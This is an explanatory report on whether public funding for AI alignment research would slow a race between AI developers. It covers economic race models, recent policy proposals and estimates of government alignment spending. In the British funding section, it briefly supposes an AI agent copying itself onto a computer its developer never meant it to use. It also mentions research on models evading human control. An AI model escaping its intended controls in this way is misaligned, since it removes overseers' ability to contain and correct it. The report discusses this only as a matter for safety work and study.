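Two bills in the US Congress would strengthen federal oversight of AI. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced one of them, by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). It would establish in law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that works on AI standards and testing, and authorise its funding. Authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would have to provide the money separately. Even then, the centre could spend the money on testing instead of alignment research.

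In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a more drastic bill, which would ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). A ban addresses the race directly by outlawing what developers are racing to build. However, an American ban wouldn't stop developers in other countries, and some Americans would oppose it for that reason.

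In a July white paper, the Paris Peace Forum (2026), an organisation that promotes international cooperation, examined who funds public-interest research that anticipates how people might misuse AI in cyberspace, and why the current effort falls short. Such research could help protect power grids and other infrastructure, but it addresses misuse rather than alignment.

Middle powers are countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, which have influence over AI but don't lead its development. Astralis Foundation, a private funder, offered about $10 million for ideas about what these countries should do, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Its call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, had a deadline of 23 October 2026. One of the call's themes is helping the great powers to coordinate, which bears directly on racing. It also suggests that middle powers could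 evaluate AI systems independently or verify agreements as neutral parties. The money is philanthropic and pays for work on policy and strategy, though that work might persuade governments to fund alignment research.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on AI, which he named the Manchester Compact. He wants to reach it during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four guardrails:

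- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

None of the four includes money for research. The Prime Minister's Office does mention £500 million in the latest Budget, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. But the £500 million is for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting British schools, hospitals and councils, not for an international fund. Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute, which would help them evaluate models.

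The lack of research money matters because countries could sign the Compact in good faith and have no way to meet its first guardrail. The day before Burnham's announcement, the institute's leaders wrote to him that no known method can guarantee that an AI model "consistently acts as its developers intend" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They also saw no reliable evidence that current techniques could keep more capable systems safe.

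A research fund would be an obvious addition. The institute already leads the Alignment Project, so Britain could invite other G20 members to contribute to it instead of setting up a new fund. The terms may still change, since the institute plans to publish proposed standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14–15 December.

Burnham argues for the Compact on the grounds that people could lose control of AI systems that improve themselves. He doesn't present it as a way to end a race between countries. Common rules might still restrain a race if the leading countries accepted and enforced them. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

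The table compares the main research proposals with the Compact.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Sum | Main reason | What its authors expect to slow racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety research (Nota, 2015, cited by Everitt and colleagues) | Governments | None given | Regulation may limit AI's benefits | No claim reported |
| Regulator's safety laboratory (Chidambaram, 2017) | Organisations that profit from AI, through a tax | None given | Safety research offers too few rewards | The regulator |
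| Grants through US agencies (Cold Takes, undated) | US government | None given | Little risk of doing harm | Intelligence about other countries |
| Share of AI research budgets (Bengio and colleagues, 2023) | Technology companies and public funders | At least one-third | Safety research lags behind | Regulation and international agreements |
| Global funds (IDAIS, 2024) | Mainly governments and philanthropists | "A significant fraction" of global AI R&D spending | Independent research and verification | Agreements that countries can verify |
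| Manchester Compact (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) | Not applicable | No research money | Keeping humans in control | No claim |

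## Would more alignment research slow the race?

More alignment research probably wouldn't slow the race on its own. In most formal models of an AI race, better safety methods lower the risk of disaster, but developers keep racing. In some models, developers offset part of the safety gain by going faster. The main exception is research that reduces the burden of caution enough for rivals to hold back together. These models can't predict what real companies and governments will do, but they can help identify which incentives a research grant changes.

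### Spending safety on speed

A made-up example, simpler than any of the published models, illustrates the problem. A developer chooses its speed, *v*, which earns it *bv*. The risk of a disaster is *v*²/(2*k*), where *k* is the amount of safety knowledge available, and a disaster costs the developer *L*. It picks the speed that maximises

*bv* − *Lv*²/(2*k*).

Going slightly faster gains the developer *b* per unit of speed and raises its expected loss by *Lv*/*k* per unit. The developer speeds up until the gain equals the added loss, at *v* = *bk*/*L*. If *b* is 1, *L* is 10 and *k* is 1, it chooses a speed of 0.1, and the risk is 0.005.

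If public research doubles *k* to 2, the risk at the old speed halves to 0.0025. But extra speed has also become less dangerous, so the developer doubles its speed to 0.2, and the risk rises to 0.01, twice what it was before the research. The developer's expected payoff rises from 0.05 to 0.1. If bystanders would also lose 90 in a disaster, their expected loss rises from 0.45 to 0.9.

But if the developer can't go faster than 0.1, perhaps because it has no more chips or because a law forbids it, it stays at 0.1 and the risk falls to 0.0025. A looser limit would also reduce the risk, as long as it kept the developer from speeding up by more than about 41%.

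The effect of alignment research on a developer's speed depends on why the developer wasn't already going faster. If it was holding back for fear of a disaster, research removes some of that fear, and with it some of the reason to go slowly. A developer that was short of chips would continue at the same speed, but more safely.

Racing raises *b*, the reward for speed. Doubling *b* doubles the developer's speed and quadruples the risk. Safety research doesn't touch that reward.

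Economists call it risk compensation when people take more risks because a safety measure has made those risks less dangerous. Drivers wearing seat belts may drive a little faster, for example, but this usually cancels only part of the safety benefit. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* warns that in AI, competition could cancel all of it. The web app is based on a model by Robert Trager and four colleagues, in which companies trade safety against performance. After a safety breakthrough, a company can build the same system more safely or build a more powerful and riskier one to beat its rivals.

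In this model, small breakthroughs may not make anyone safer. Total safety improves only when alignment becomes so cheap that companies reach a "performance boundary", where further performance is prohibitively expensive. Safety research can therefore help most when companies are reckless, because they are already at the boundary. Careful companies can still increase performance, and a small safety improvement may tempt them to do so. Modeling Cooperation adds that a breakthrough could raise total risk, but only under assumptions that are unlikely to hold in practice.

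The boundary can also move if an alignment method helps researchers build more powerful systems. Companies can then advance further, and some risk compensation returns. Dual-use research is therefore less valuable to a funder who wants to reduce risk than its safety benefits alone would suggest.

Some safety improvements give developers no reason to speed up. The made-up example could include a further risk of 0.004 that is the same at every speed, perhaps from a flaw in a training method that everybody uses. Research that halves this risk doesn't make extra speed any less dangerous, so the developer stays at a speed of 0.1 and the total risk falls from 0.009 to 0.007.

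States may behave in a similar way. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models two states that can deploy a technology before they have learned to use it safely. If the states are avoiding the riskiest versions, making those versions safer can tempt the states to deploy them, which reduces or reverses the safety benefit. A state that already uses the riskiest version can't switch to a riskier one, so it doesn't lose the benefit in this way.

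Frontier developers are somewhere between the two cases. They can't buy unlimited chips, but they can move the chips they have from serving customers to building the next model.

### Cheaper caution and safer recklessness

Alignment research can make careful development easier or reduce the danger of careless development. These two results have opposite effects on a race, and much research probably produces both.

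Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, model a race that lasts many rounds. Careful developers pay for precautions. Careless developers skip them and move faster, but risk a disaster that wipes out all their gains. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy pays better. If the final prize is large and careless developers move 50% faster, the formulas give three outcomes, depending on the probability that carelessness ends in disaster:

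- Above about 78%, developers become careful without any outside pressure.
- Between 33% and 78%, they become careless, even though they would do better if all of them were careful.
- Below 33%, they become careless, and as a group they do better that way.

Suppose the probability is 80%, so developers are careful. Research that cuts it to 70% makes carelessness the better strategy, and developers start taking a large risk they had been avoiding. Now suppose the probability is 75% and developers are careless. If research makes precautions quicker and cuts the careless developers' speed advantage from 50% to 10%, the first threshold falls to about 70% and developers become careful.

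A funder who cares about the race should therefore prefer research that makes precautions faster and cheaper. The model's percentages mean little for real AI, partly because a disaster in the model hurts only the careless developer. If a disaster could also hurt the public, they might not accept carelessness even below 33%.

Han and colleagues also let careful developers give up some of their own speed to slow down a careless developer as a penalty or speed up another careful one as a reward. Penalties can make developers careful, but they can also hold back innovation when the risk is low enough to be worth taking. Rewards avoid that problem, and they can make a race safer by making it faster, provided that only careful developers get them.

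Publicly funded alignment research, as a global public good, also helps careless developers, because a government that publishes its results can't withhold them from anyone. The government could still reserve other kinds of help, such as staff or testing facilities, for developers that follow safety precautions.

Fudenberg and Koh provide the best theoretical support for the hope that research could slow a race. Their model of two firms includes a safety threshold that rises steadily as safety research progresses, and disaster is a risk only while the more advanced firm is above it. Firms that advance exactly as fast as the threshold are "pacing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for something like pacing in September 2026, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for it.

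Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and disasters occur at a constant rate of 0.9 above the threshold. What the firms do then depends on how fast safety research moves compared with their own top speed:

- At 5% of top speed, pacing costs each firm 0.95 in lost growth, even if both do it. That is more than the 0.9 they gain by avoiding disaster, so they race.
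- At 50%, joint pacing costs only 0.5, so both firms prefer it to racing. But a firm that slows down alone gives up 1.0, because its rival keeps advancing. Racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- At 60%, slowing down alone costs 0.8, which is less than 0.9. A firm would slow down even if its rival didn't, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Faster safety research can thus turn a race into joint restraint, because firms lose less by holding back. Firms that hold back still advance as fast as safety research does, so a funder who speeds up that research also speeds up AI development, but the firms take no risk.

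Whether the research slows the race also depends on what it improves. If it halved the disaster rate above the threshold to 0.45 but left the threshold moving at 50% of top speed, the firms would race, because avoiding disaster would no longer be worth the 0.5 lost to joint pacing.

The effect is weaker if the danger grows in proportion to how far the firms exceed the threshold. A slight overshoot is then hardly dangerous, so racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can. Firms that could restrain each other may therefore still race, and more research money won't necessarily change that.

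### Subsidising the developers

A university grant doesn't change developers' costs, but governments could also offer developers cheap compute and hope that they use it for safety. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) examine what happens when developers can choose how to split their compute between safety and performance. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race, but it may also make the system harder to keep safe.

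Cheaper compute for everyone makes a disaster more likely if better performance makes safety much harder to achieve. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them. If doubling performance cuts the odds of safety by a factor of about 2.8, then doubling the compute spent on both lowers those odds by 16%, so odds of 9 to 1 become about 7.6 to 1. If doubling performance cuts the odds by a factor of only about 1.4, the same 9-to-1 odds rise to about 10.7 to 1. For two identical developers, raising the price of compute improves safety in the first case and reduces it in the second.

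A huge subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely. When the trade-off between safety and performance is steep, subsidising the weaker developer narrows the gap between the two, and both cut corners on safety. Subsidising the stronger one is better, but giving no subsidy can be better than either.

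Subsidising the more cautious developer, meaning the one that considers a disaster worse, is not generally safer. Its rival may cut corners to keep up, and the cautious developer may not be able to make up for that. In many of the cases that Jensen and colleagues computed, subsidising the less cautious developer was safer, because its lead reduced the competitive pressure on it.

These results come from solving the model for many sets of parameter values, so they are not proven to hold in general. The result about huge subsidies also assumes that developers want performance only to win the race. A developer that values a more powerful system for its own sake might keep spending on performance after its rivals had given up.

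*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that giving each firm more resources has mixed effects. It always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Above that size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and the entry of a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances.

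Cheap compute for independent alignment researchers doesn't directly help a developer win the race. A government that funds developers instead would need to check that the money adds to their safety work. Otherwise a developer could accept the money, cut its own safety spending by the same amount, and spend the savings on performance.

### Making victory less valuable

Taxes, prizes and procurement change what developers compete for. Economists often model such races as contests in which every team pays for its own research but only the winner gets the prize. Suppose a team's chance of winning equals its share of all research spending, the prize is worth 100, and entering costs 10. Three teams enter and spend about 22 each, or 67 in total. A fourth would not recover its entry cost. With a 50% tax on the prize, only two teams enter, and they spend 12.5 each, or 25 in total.

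The second prize that the World Economic Forum article proposed would have a less certain effect. A consolation prize makes losing less bad, so each team spends less, but it also attracts more teams. If every loser got 5, a fourth team would enter, and total spending would rise to about 71.

A tax reduces the value of winning for careful and careless teams alike, but governments can use their purchasing to reduce it only for careless ones. Suppose winning is worth 100, of which 40 comes from government contracts. If only systems that pass an alignment test qualify for those contracts, a careless winner gets 60 and a careful one still gets 100. This works only if the test is hard to cheat and the contracts are large enough to change how teams behave. Both policies also need to apply internationally, since a tax in one country leaves the full prize available to teams elsewhere.

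Developers could also agree to share the prize. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study a pledge to give away much of any enormous profit from AI, which takes effect only if every competitor signs. They add the pledge to the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which two evenly matched teams with maximum enmity accept a 50% risk of disaster. If both teams pledge two-thirds of the prize to causes that they value half as much as keeping the money, winning is worth 2/3 and losing 1/3, instead of 1 and 0. With less to gain from winning, both teams choose complete safety. Each team's expected payoff also rises from 0.25 to 0.5, so both have a reason to sign.

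Unlike safety research, the pledge directly reduces the motive to race. A tax on windfall profits could do the same if the government spent the proceeds on things the rivals valued. If a rival thought the spending as bad as a disaster, sharing the prize would not slow the race. The money also could not pay for the alignment research the winner needed, because it would arrive after the race was over.

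### A race that takes 18 months

The economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives the most detailed estimate of what safety research can do in a race. It models three developers that start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers, and a catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a slower developer understands more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability.

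The developers finish in 18 months when they race, and in 69 months under a common rule that sets the same pace for everyone and maximises their joint payoff.

| Situation, with 5% of compute on safety | Compute for capability research | Months to finish | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Common rule that can delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
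| No advantage from arriving first | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Gan explains the gap by calculating how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, where a total of 0.12 corresponds to about an 11% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total by 0.0025, which is enough to offset the later profits. A developer acting alone bears only a third of the danger its speed creates, so it requires three times the reduction, or 0.0075. Competition for the prize raises the requirement to 0.083, because the delay also helps the developer's rivals win.

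Alignment research can make each month of delay more useful, but it does not remove the reward for finishing first. Gan tests a rule that makes every developer spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%. The developers respond by taking compute away from customers and raising the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, the most the rule allows. They finish about two months sooner, but the risk of catastrophe still falls from 75.0% to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1%. With the speed rule and only 5% of compute spent on safety, the risk is 5.8%.

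A public programme that discovers better methods may be closer to another of Gan's tests, in which safety research becomes more productive. A 25% increase in productivity would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same speed, but they speed up, so it would fall only to 66%. If safety research became twice as productive, the risk would fall to 44%, compared with 32% at an unchanged speed. Across the improvements tested, faster racing cancels 26–34% of the safety gain. The remaining gain might still be well worth the cost to a government.

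Making safety research more productive can either slow the race or speed it up. If safety research were a quarter less productive than in the main case, developers would put 95% of their compute into capability research, because they would learn too little from waiting. In the main case that share falls to 50%, but it rises again if safety research becomes more productive still. A funder would therefore need to know how productive safety research already is to predict whether improving it would slow the race.

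Gan's calibration is illustrative. He takes the 18 months and the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumes that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, then sets the advantage of arriving early so that the model reproduces that choice. With these settings, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5. Because the model assumes that developers are racing, it can estimate how they would respond to different rules, but it isn't evidence that they are racing.

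The main pattern holds even with a much lower estimate of the danger. If racing carries a 25% risk, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%. Competition for the prize then accounts for an average of 44% of the difference instead of 65%, and the rest comes from developers bearing only part of the danger they create. If the risk is below about 12%, the assumed race doesn't arise, whatever value is given to the advantage of arriving early. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are 5–10%, although those estimates aren't specifically about a full-speed race.

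The common rule would also nearly halt capability research, since developers would spend only 0.06% of their compute on it. The calculation leaves out what the public would gain from having better AI sooner. The version with a 12-month limit on delay is easier to imagine as policy, but it still leaves a 47% risk. Developers in the model also choose one research share for the whole race, so unlike Fudenberg and Koh's firms, they can't change course partway through.

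### Publishing everything

In Gan's model, if all developers published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the common rule's pace without a regulator. No developer could get ahead, so none would win a prize for arriving early. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's systems equally, so each would bear the full danger its work added.

This is almost the opposite of the usual proposal to share alignment methods and keep capability research secret. Sharing only alignment methods makes everyone safer but does not reduce the reward for getting ahead.

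Complete openness is hard to achieve, however, so open publication is more useful as a thought experiment about why developers race than as a plan for stopping them. A developer that published a month late would have a month's head start, and one that kept some research private would again have a reason to race. Open publication would also give the findings to foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, and governments that see AI as a source of military power would be unlikely to accept this.

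### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from 29 September 2026. The US president signed it with the heads of five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Gan, it asks each company for four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
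- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent board committee that oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up. That conclusion follows almost directly from the model, in which developers slow down only if something limits their speed or changes the reward for it.

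The Accord could still reduce risk if audits led companies to do more or better safety research. The tests with 25% safety spending and more productive research suggest that the benefit could be large, but that faster racing would offset part of it. Gan doesn't model how well audits work, so an audit that stopped a company from releasing a dangerous system could do more good than these figures imply.

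Audits might also help companies trust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make pacing harder, and at intermediate levels of danger companies keep pacing only if the delay between development and release is short enough. An auditor could reveal a secret sprint earlier, but the Accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so rivals might not find out.

Congress could turn the four layers into law, as the Accord mentions. The safeguards would then be compulsory, but each company could still choose its speed.

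### What to combine with research funding

Public funding is most likely to lower risk without slowing anyone when chips, electricity or the law already limit how fast developers can go. It can also do so when researchers fix dangers that are equally serious however fast developers go. Even in an unrestricted race, developers may use up only part of the safety benefit by going faster, as they do in Gan's tests. A government could therefore reasonably fund alignment research while expecting the race to continue.

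Funding alignment research can backfire when fear of a disaster is holding developers back and the research makes recklessness less dangerous without making caution easier. It can also backfire when a modest subsidy narrows the gap between close rivals. Funders can reduce both dangers by supporting researchers who don't work for frontier developers and by prioritizing methods that make precautions quicker to take.

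If governments also want to slow the race, they need to limit speed or reduce the reward for it. The limit has to cover every frontier developer. In Gan's model, when one of the three developers almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of compute. The risk of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is 27% of the improvement that a rule for all three would bring.

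Developers also need reliable information about their rivals. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) notes that a developer that overestimates a rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. A developer that learns it is far behind may drop out, which lowers the risk. Such information can still be dangerous in a very close contest, as in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

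Developers have more reason to break a speed limit as safety research succeeds. In the made-up example, a limit of 0.1 doesn't affect the developer at first, because it would choose that speed anyway. After research doubles safety knowledge, the developer earns 0.075 by obeying the limit and 0.1 by ignoring it. Governments that combine research with a speed limit should therefore plan to enforce the limit more strictly as alignment methods improve.

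## How much do governments spend on alignment research?

Governments worldwide probably spend less than £100 million a year on alignment research. The estimate is rough because budgets rarely separate alignment from other AI safety work. Britain appears to spend the most, at perhaps £14–41 million in the year to March 2026. Its spending is growing, while the US federal science budget is shrinking.

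### Britain's October package

In October 2026 the British government announced a package of AI spending that could easily pass for a large alignment programme. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the main items, and Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) puts the total at around £600 million. The listed items come to £621 million:

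| Item | Sum | Alignment research? |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, including a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats | £165m | No |
| AI-powered cyber defences and a centre for finding software weaknesses | £130m | No |
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Partly |
| Fund that invests in British AI companies | £60m | No |
| AI research and procurement contracts | £60m | Probably not |
| Regional mayors, economic research, a chip design academy and a prize for public policy uses of AI | £86m | No |

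Biosecurity and cyber defence account for nearly half the package, and the institute gets 19%. The Treasury mentions testing, research and technical standards in describing the institute's £120 million, but doesn't say how the money is split between them or what period it covers. If 10% went to alignment research, that would be £12 million, or 2% of the package. If 40% did, it would be £48 million, or 8%. At those shares, quoting the whole package as alignment funding would overstate the amount by a factor of at least 13.

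The total also differs between sources. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports more than £700 million on Budget day, four days after the Treasury's announcement. A month later, the Prime Minister's Office referred to £500 million in the Budget. The two totals presumably cover different items.

One item that Koopman adds, the £40 million that the National Agentic Security Unit will receive, is hard to classify. The unit will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. If an AI agent copied itself onto a computer that its developer never meant it to use, the unit might find the copy and shut it down. That would be valuable, but researchers would still need to learn how to build an agent that doesn't do this. The unit's work is closer to emergency response than to alignment research, although its records of such incidents could help alignment researchers.

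OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models. These credits are not public money, and providing them may cost the companies less than their face value.

### Rules for a fair count

Four rules prevent most of the mistakes that the October package invites:

- Count only alignment research, and leave out general AI research, cybersecurity, misuse prevention and routine model testing.
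- Keep announced, planned and spent money apart.
- Divide a multi-year sum by its number of years. If the period is unknown, show how the answer depends on it.
- Count each pound once. The Alignment Project's £27 million includes money from companies and other governments, and some of the rest may come from the AI Security Institute's own budget, so adding the two could count the same money twice.

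Planned and actual spending can differ widely. Britain's science department, DSIT (2025), listed £184 million in 2025–26 for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds risky research. ARIA spent £152 million, about 17% less, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025—26* (2026). ARIA doesn't try to spend its whole allowance, because it moves money between projects as results come in. Even its signed agreements, worth £514 million in March 2026, let it stop future payments with 60 days' notice.

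### What Britain spends

ARIA's accounts contain the firmest figures for any country, because they record money already spent. They list £2.3 million for "Mathematics for Safe AI" in 2024–25 and £14.6 million in 2025–26. This heading covers Safeguarded AI, a programme that seeks mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave. For example, an AI system running a power grid might need a proof that its instructions would never overload a line. ARIA announced £59 million for Safeguarded AI but spent less than a third of that in those two years.

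Not all of the £14.6 million is clearly for alignment. During the year, ARIA redirected parts of Safeguarded AI towards the technical foundations and tools that future approaches will need. Tools for writing and checking proofs can help alignment researchers, but engineers can also use them to make any kind of software more reliable. Counting between half and all of the money as alignment funding gives £7.3–14.6 million.

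ARIA also spent £23.1 million on research into much more efficient computers for AI, an area it calls "Nature Computes Better". In February 2026, ARIA announced another £50 million for a laboratory in this area that aims to reduce the cost of large AI systems. Cheaper computing could help alignment researchers run experiments, but it could also help developers build powerful systems sooner. A government that funds both alignment and cheaper computing may therefore not slow the race overall.

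The AI Security Institute has a bigger budget, but less of it can be clearly identified as alignment spending. DSIT planned £66 million for the institute in 2025–26. By the end of that year, the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT (2026). Testing is a large part of its work, and it also publishes Inspect, a free software platform for testing AI systems.

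In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), said the institute's own research studies whether models could evade human control and how inclined they are to take misaligned actions, while the Alignment Project supports methods of building systems that follow people's goals.

The institute's other grants are small and cover much more than alignment. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that offers £50,000–200,000 per project for research in fields such as cyber-attacks and AI misuse. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives the fund's total as £5 million, enough for 25 to 100 projects. Researchers anywhere in the world can apply, so some British money may pay for work abroad. The institute asks for research that wouldn't happen without the grant, a sensible condition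 because companies already pay for some safety work.

The British estimate of £14–41 million combines ARIA's share with £6.6–26.4 million from the institute. The institute's figure assumes that 10–40% of its £66 million went to alignment research, because the published budget has no such breakdown. More extreme assumptions would put the British total at £7 million if the institute did no alignment research and only half of ARIA's money counted, or £81 million if all the money from both counted.

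### The United States

The United States spends far more on science than Britain, but its alignment spending is harder to find. The National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists AI and "Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace" among the agency's cross-cutting investments. It doesn't list alignment separately among them, though some of the AI money may support it.

An earlier programme from the US National Science Foundation, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, came closer to funding alignment research. In 2023 it awarded $10.9 million for research on AI systems that stay safe in unfamiliar conditions. Open Philanthropy, a private funder, contributed to the programme, so not all of the money was public.

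DARPA has long funded work on reliable AI and on software with mathematical guarantees, much of it for military systems. A project that proves a drone will stay within its flight limits might produce methods useful for alignment, but the results might apply only to drones. Estimating how much DARPA spends on alignment would therefore require judging its projects one by one.

Congress allowed the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, up to $10 million for 2024.

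The $5 billion federal pledge for AI in science doesn't count as alignment spending under these rules, because it pays for grants, datasets and research facilities that help scientists use AI. Kovac reports that the money will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, so some of it may be redirected from existing budgets. Spending 1% of it on alignment would provide $50 million, close to the top of the British range.

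### Other countries

Canada's figures have the same problem as Britain's, on a smaller scale. Evertiq's *Canada commits CAD 2.4bn to grow its AI sector* reports C$50 million for a Canadian AI Safety Institute, about 2% of the package. Computing capacity received C$2 billion. If the C$50 million lasted five years, the institute would have C$10 million a year for all its work, including any alignment research.

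Singapore's safety institute grew out of the Digital Trust Centre, which the government set up in 2022 with S$50 million. The centre's original remit included technology for protecting private data, so most of that sum may have had little to do with alignment. Australia announced A$29.9 million in 2025 to set up an AI Safety Institute. In the same year, the European Commission sought contractors to provide about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, mainly to support enforcement of the EU's AI Act. They would help it assess several risks, including loss of control. The EU also funds AI projects through its main research programme, where alignment work can be hard to distinguish from broader research on "trustworthy" AI.

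Alignment spending is even harder to count in Japan, South Korea and China. Japan's safety institute sits inside an existing technology agency, South Korea's is inside a public research laboratory, and China's counterpart is a network of existing institutions. Alignment researchers in these countries may draw on much larger general budgets, so the lack of a separate figure doesn't mean they receive nothing. China is the biggest unknown, because it funds so much AI research that even a small share could exceed British spending on alignment.

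| Country or body | Sum | Period | Status | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, ARIA's Mathematics for Safe AI | £14.6m | 2025–26 | Spent | Half to all |
| Britain, AI Security Institute | £66m | 2025–26 | Planned | Perhaps 10–40% |
| Britain, extra money for the institute | £120m | Not specified | Announced | Unknown share |
| US, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $10.9m | Grants awarded in 2023 | Awarded, with some private money | Probably much of it |
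| US, AI Safety Institute | Up to $10m | 2024 | Allocated | Unknown, mostly standards and testing |
| US, DARPA | No separate figure | Not applicable | Not applicable | Some related military research |
| Canada, AI Safety Institute | C$50m | Perhaps five years | Announced | Unknown share |
| EU, technical help with AI safety | About €9m | Several years | Offered to contractors in 2025 | Little, mostly assessment |
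| Singapore, Digital Trust Centre | S$50m | Several years from 2022 | Announced | Probably little |
| Australia, AI Safety Institute | A$29.9m | Several years | Announced | Unknown share |
| Japan, South Korea and China | No separate figure | Not applicable | Not applicable | Unknown |

The worldwide estimate generously assumes that all the American, Canadian, European, Singaporean and Australian money went to alignment, and that each multi-year sum lasted four years. On these assumptions, that money would add roughly £30 million a year to Britain's £14–41 million, for a total of no more than about £70 million. DARPA, the EU's research programme, and the three Asian countries without separate figures could add more, so £100 million is only a rough ceiling.

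### Companies and philanthropists

A single philanthropic funder can match a government at this scale. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in one call for proposals. That is about £30 million at the exchange rate Reuters used for the October package, well within the range for Britain's annual alignment spending. The comparison isn't exact, because the call also covered some work on testing models.

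Companies may well spend more than governments and philanthropists combined, but they disclose too little to confirm this. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had already secured to aligning highly capable systems, over four years. It disbanded the team responsible in less than a year. Outsiders had no accounts showing how much of the compute the team had received. Companies would also struggle, as governments do, to decide what counts as alignment research, because it overlaps with product development.

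Total spending is easier to compare. Reuters reports that Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year, or about £9 billion. The ratio of British public alignment spending to that figure is:

- £14 million ÷ £9 billion, or about 0.16%, at the low end of the British estimate;
- £41 million ÷ £9 billion, or about 0.46%, at the high end;
- £81 million ÷ £9 billion, or about 0.9%, if everything that ARIA's safe AI research and the AI Security Institute cost were alignment research.

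The main uncertainty is what share of the institute's spending goes to alignment. Anthropic's year and the government's financial year also differ by a few months, and Anthropic's expenses include its own safety research. None of this changes the comparison much. The British government spent less than 1% as much on alignment as one frontier developer spent on everything. Even the £41 million estimate is only about 0.05% of each $100 billion that the industry invests in data centres.

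If Anthropic spent 1% of its operating expenses on alignment, that would be £90 million, probably more than all the world's governments spend on it. At this level of spending, governments can pay for research that companies neglect, but they can't expect to set the direction of the whole field. The gap between company and government budgets doesn't prove that governments spend too little, because most of a frontier developer's money pays for things such as chips and electricity, and a mathematician working on alignment may need very little of either.

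The difference in scale also makes it easy for companies to cancel out public spending through crowding out, where public money replaces private spending instead of adding to it. If the £41 million in British funding led Anthropic to cut its own alignment research by the same amount, the cut would be less than 0.5% of the company's expenses. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but a government would struggle to notice such a small change because Anthropic doesn't publish its alignment budget.

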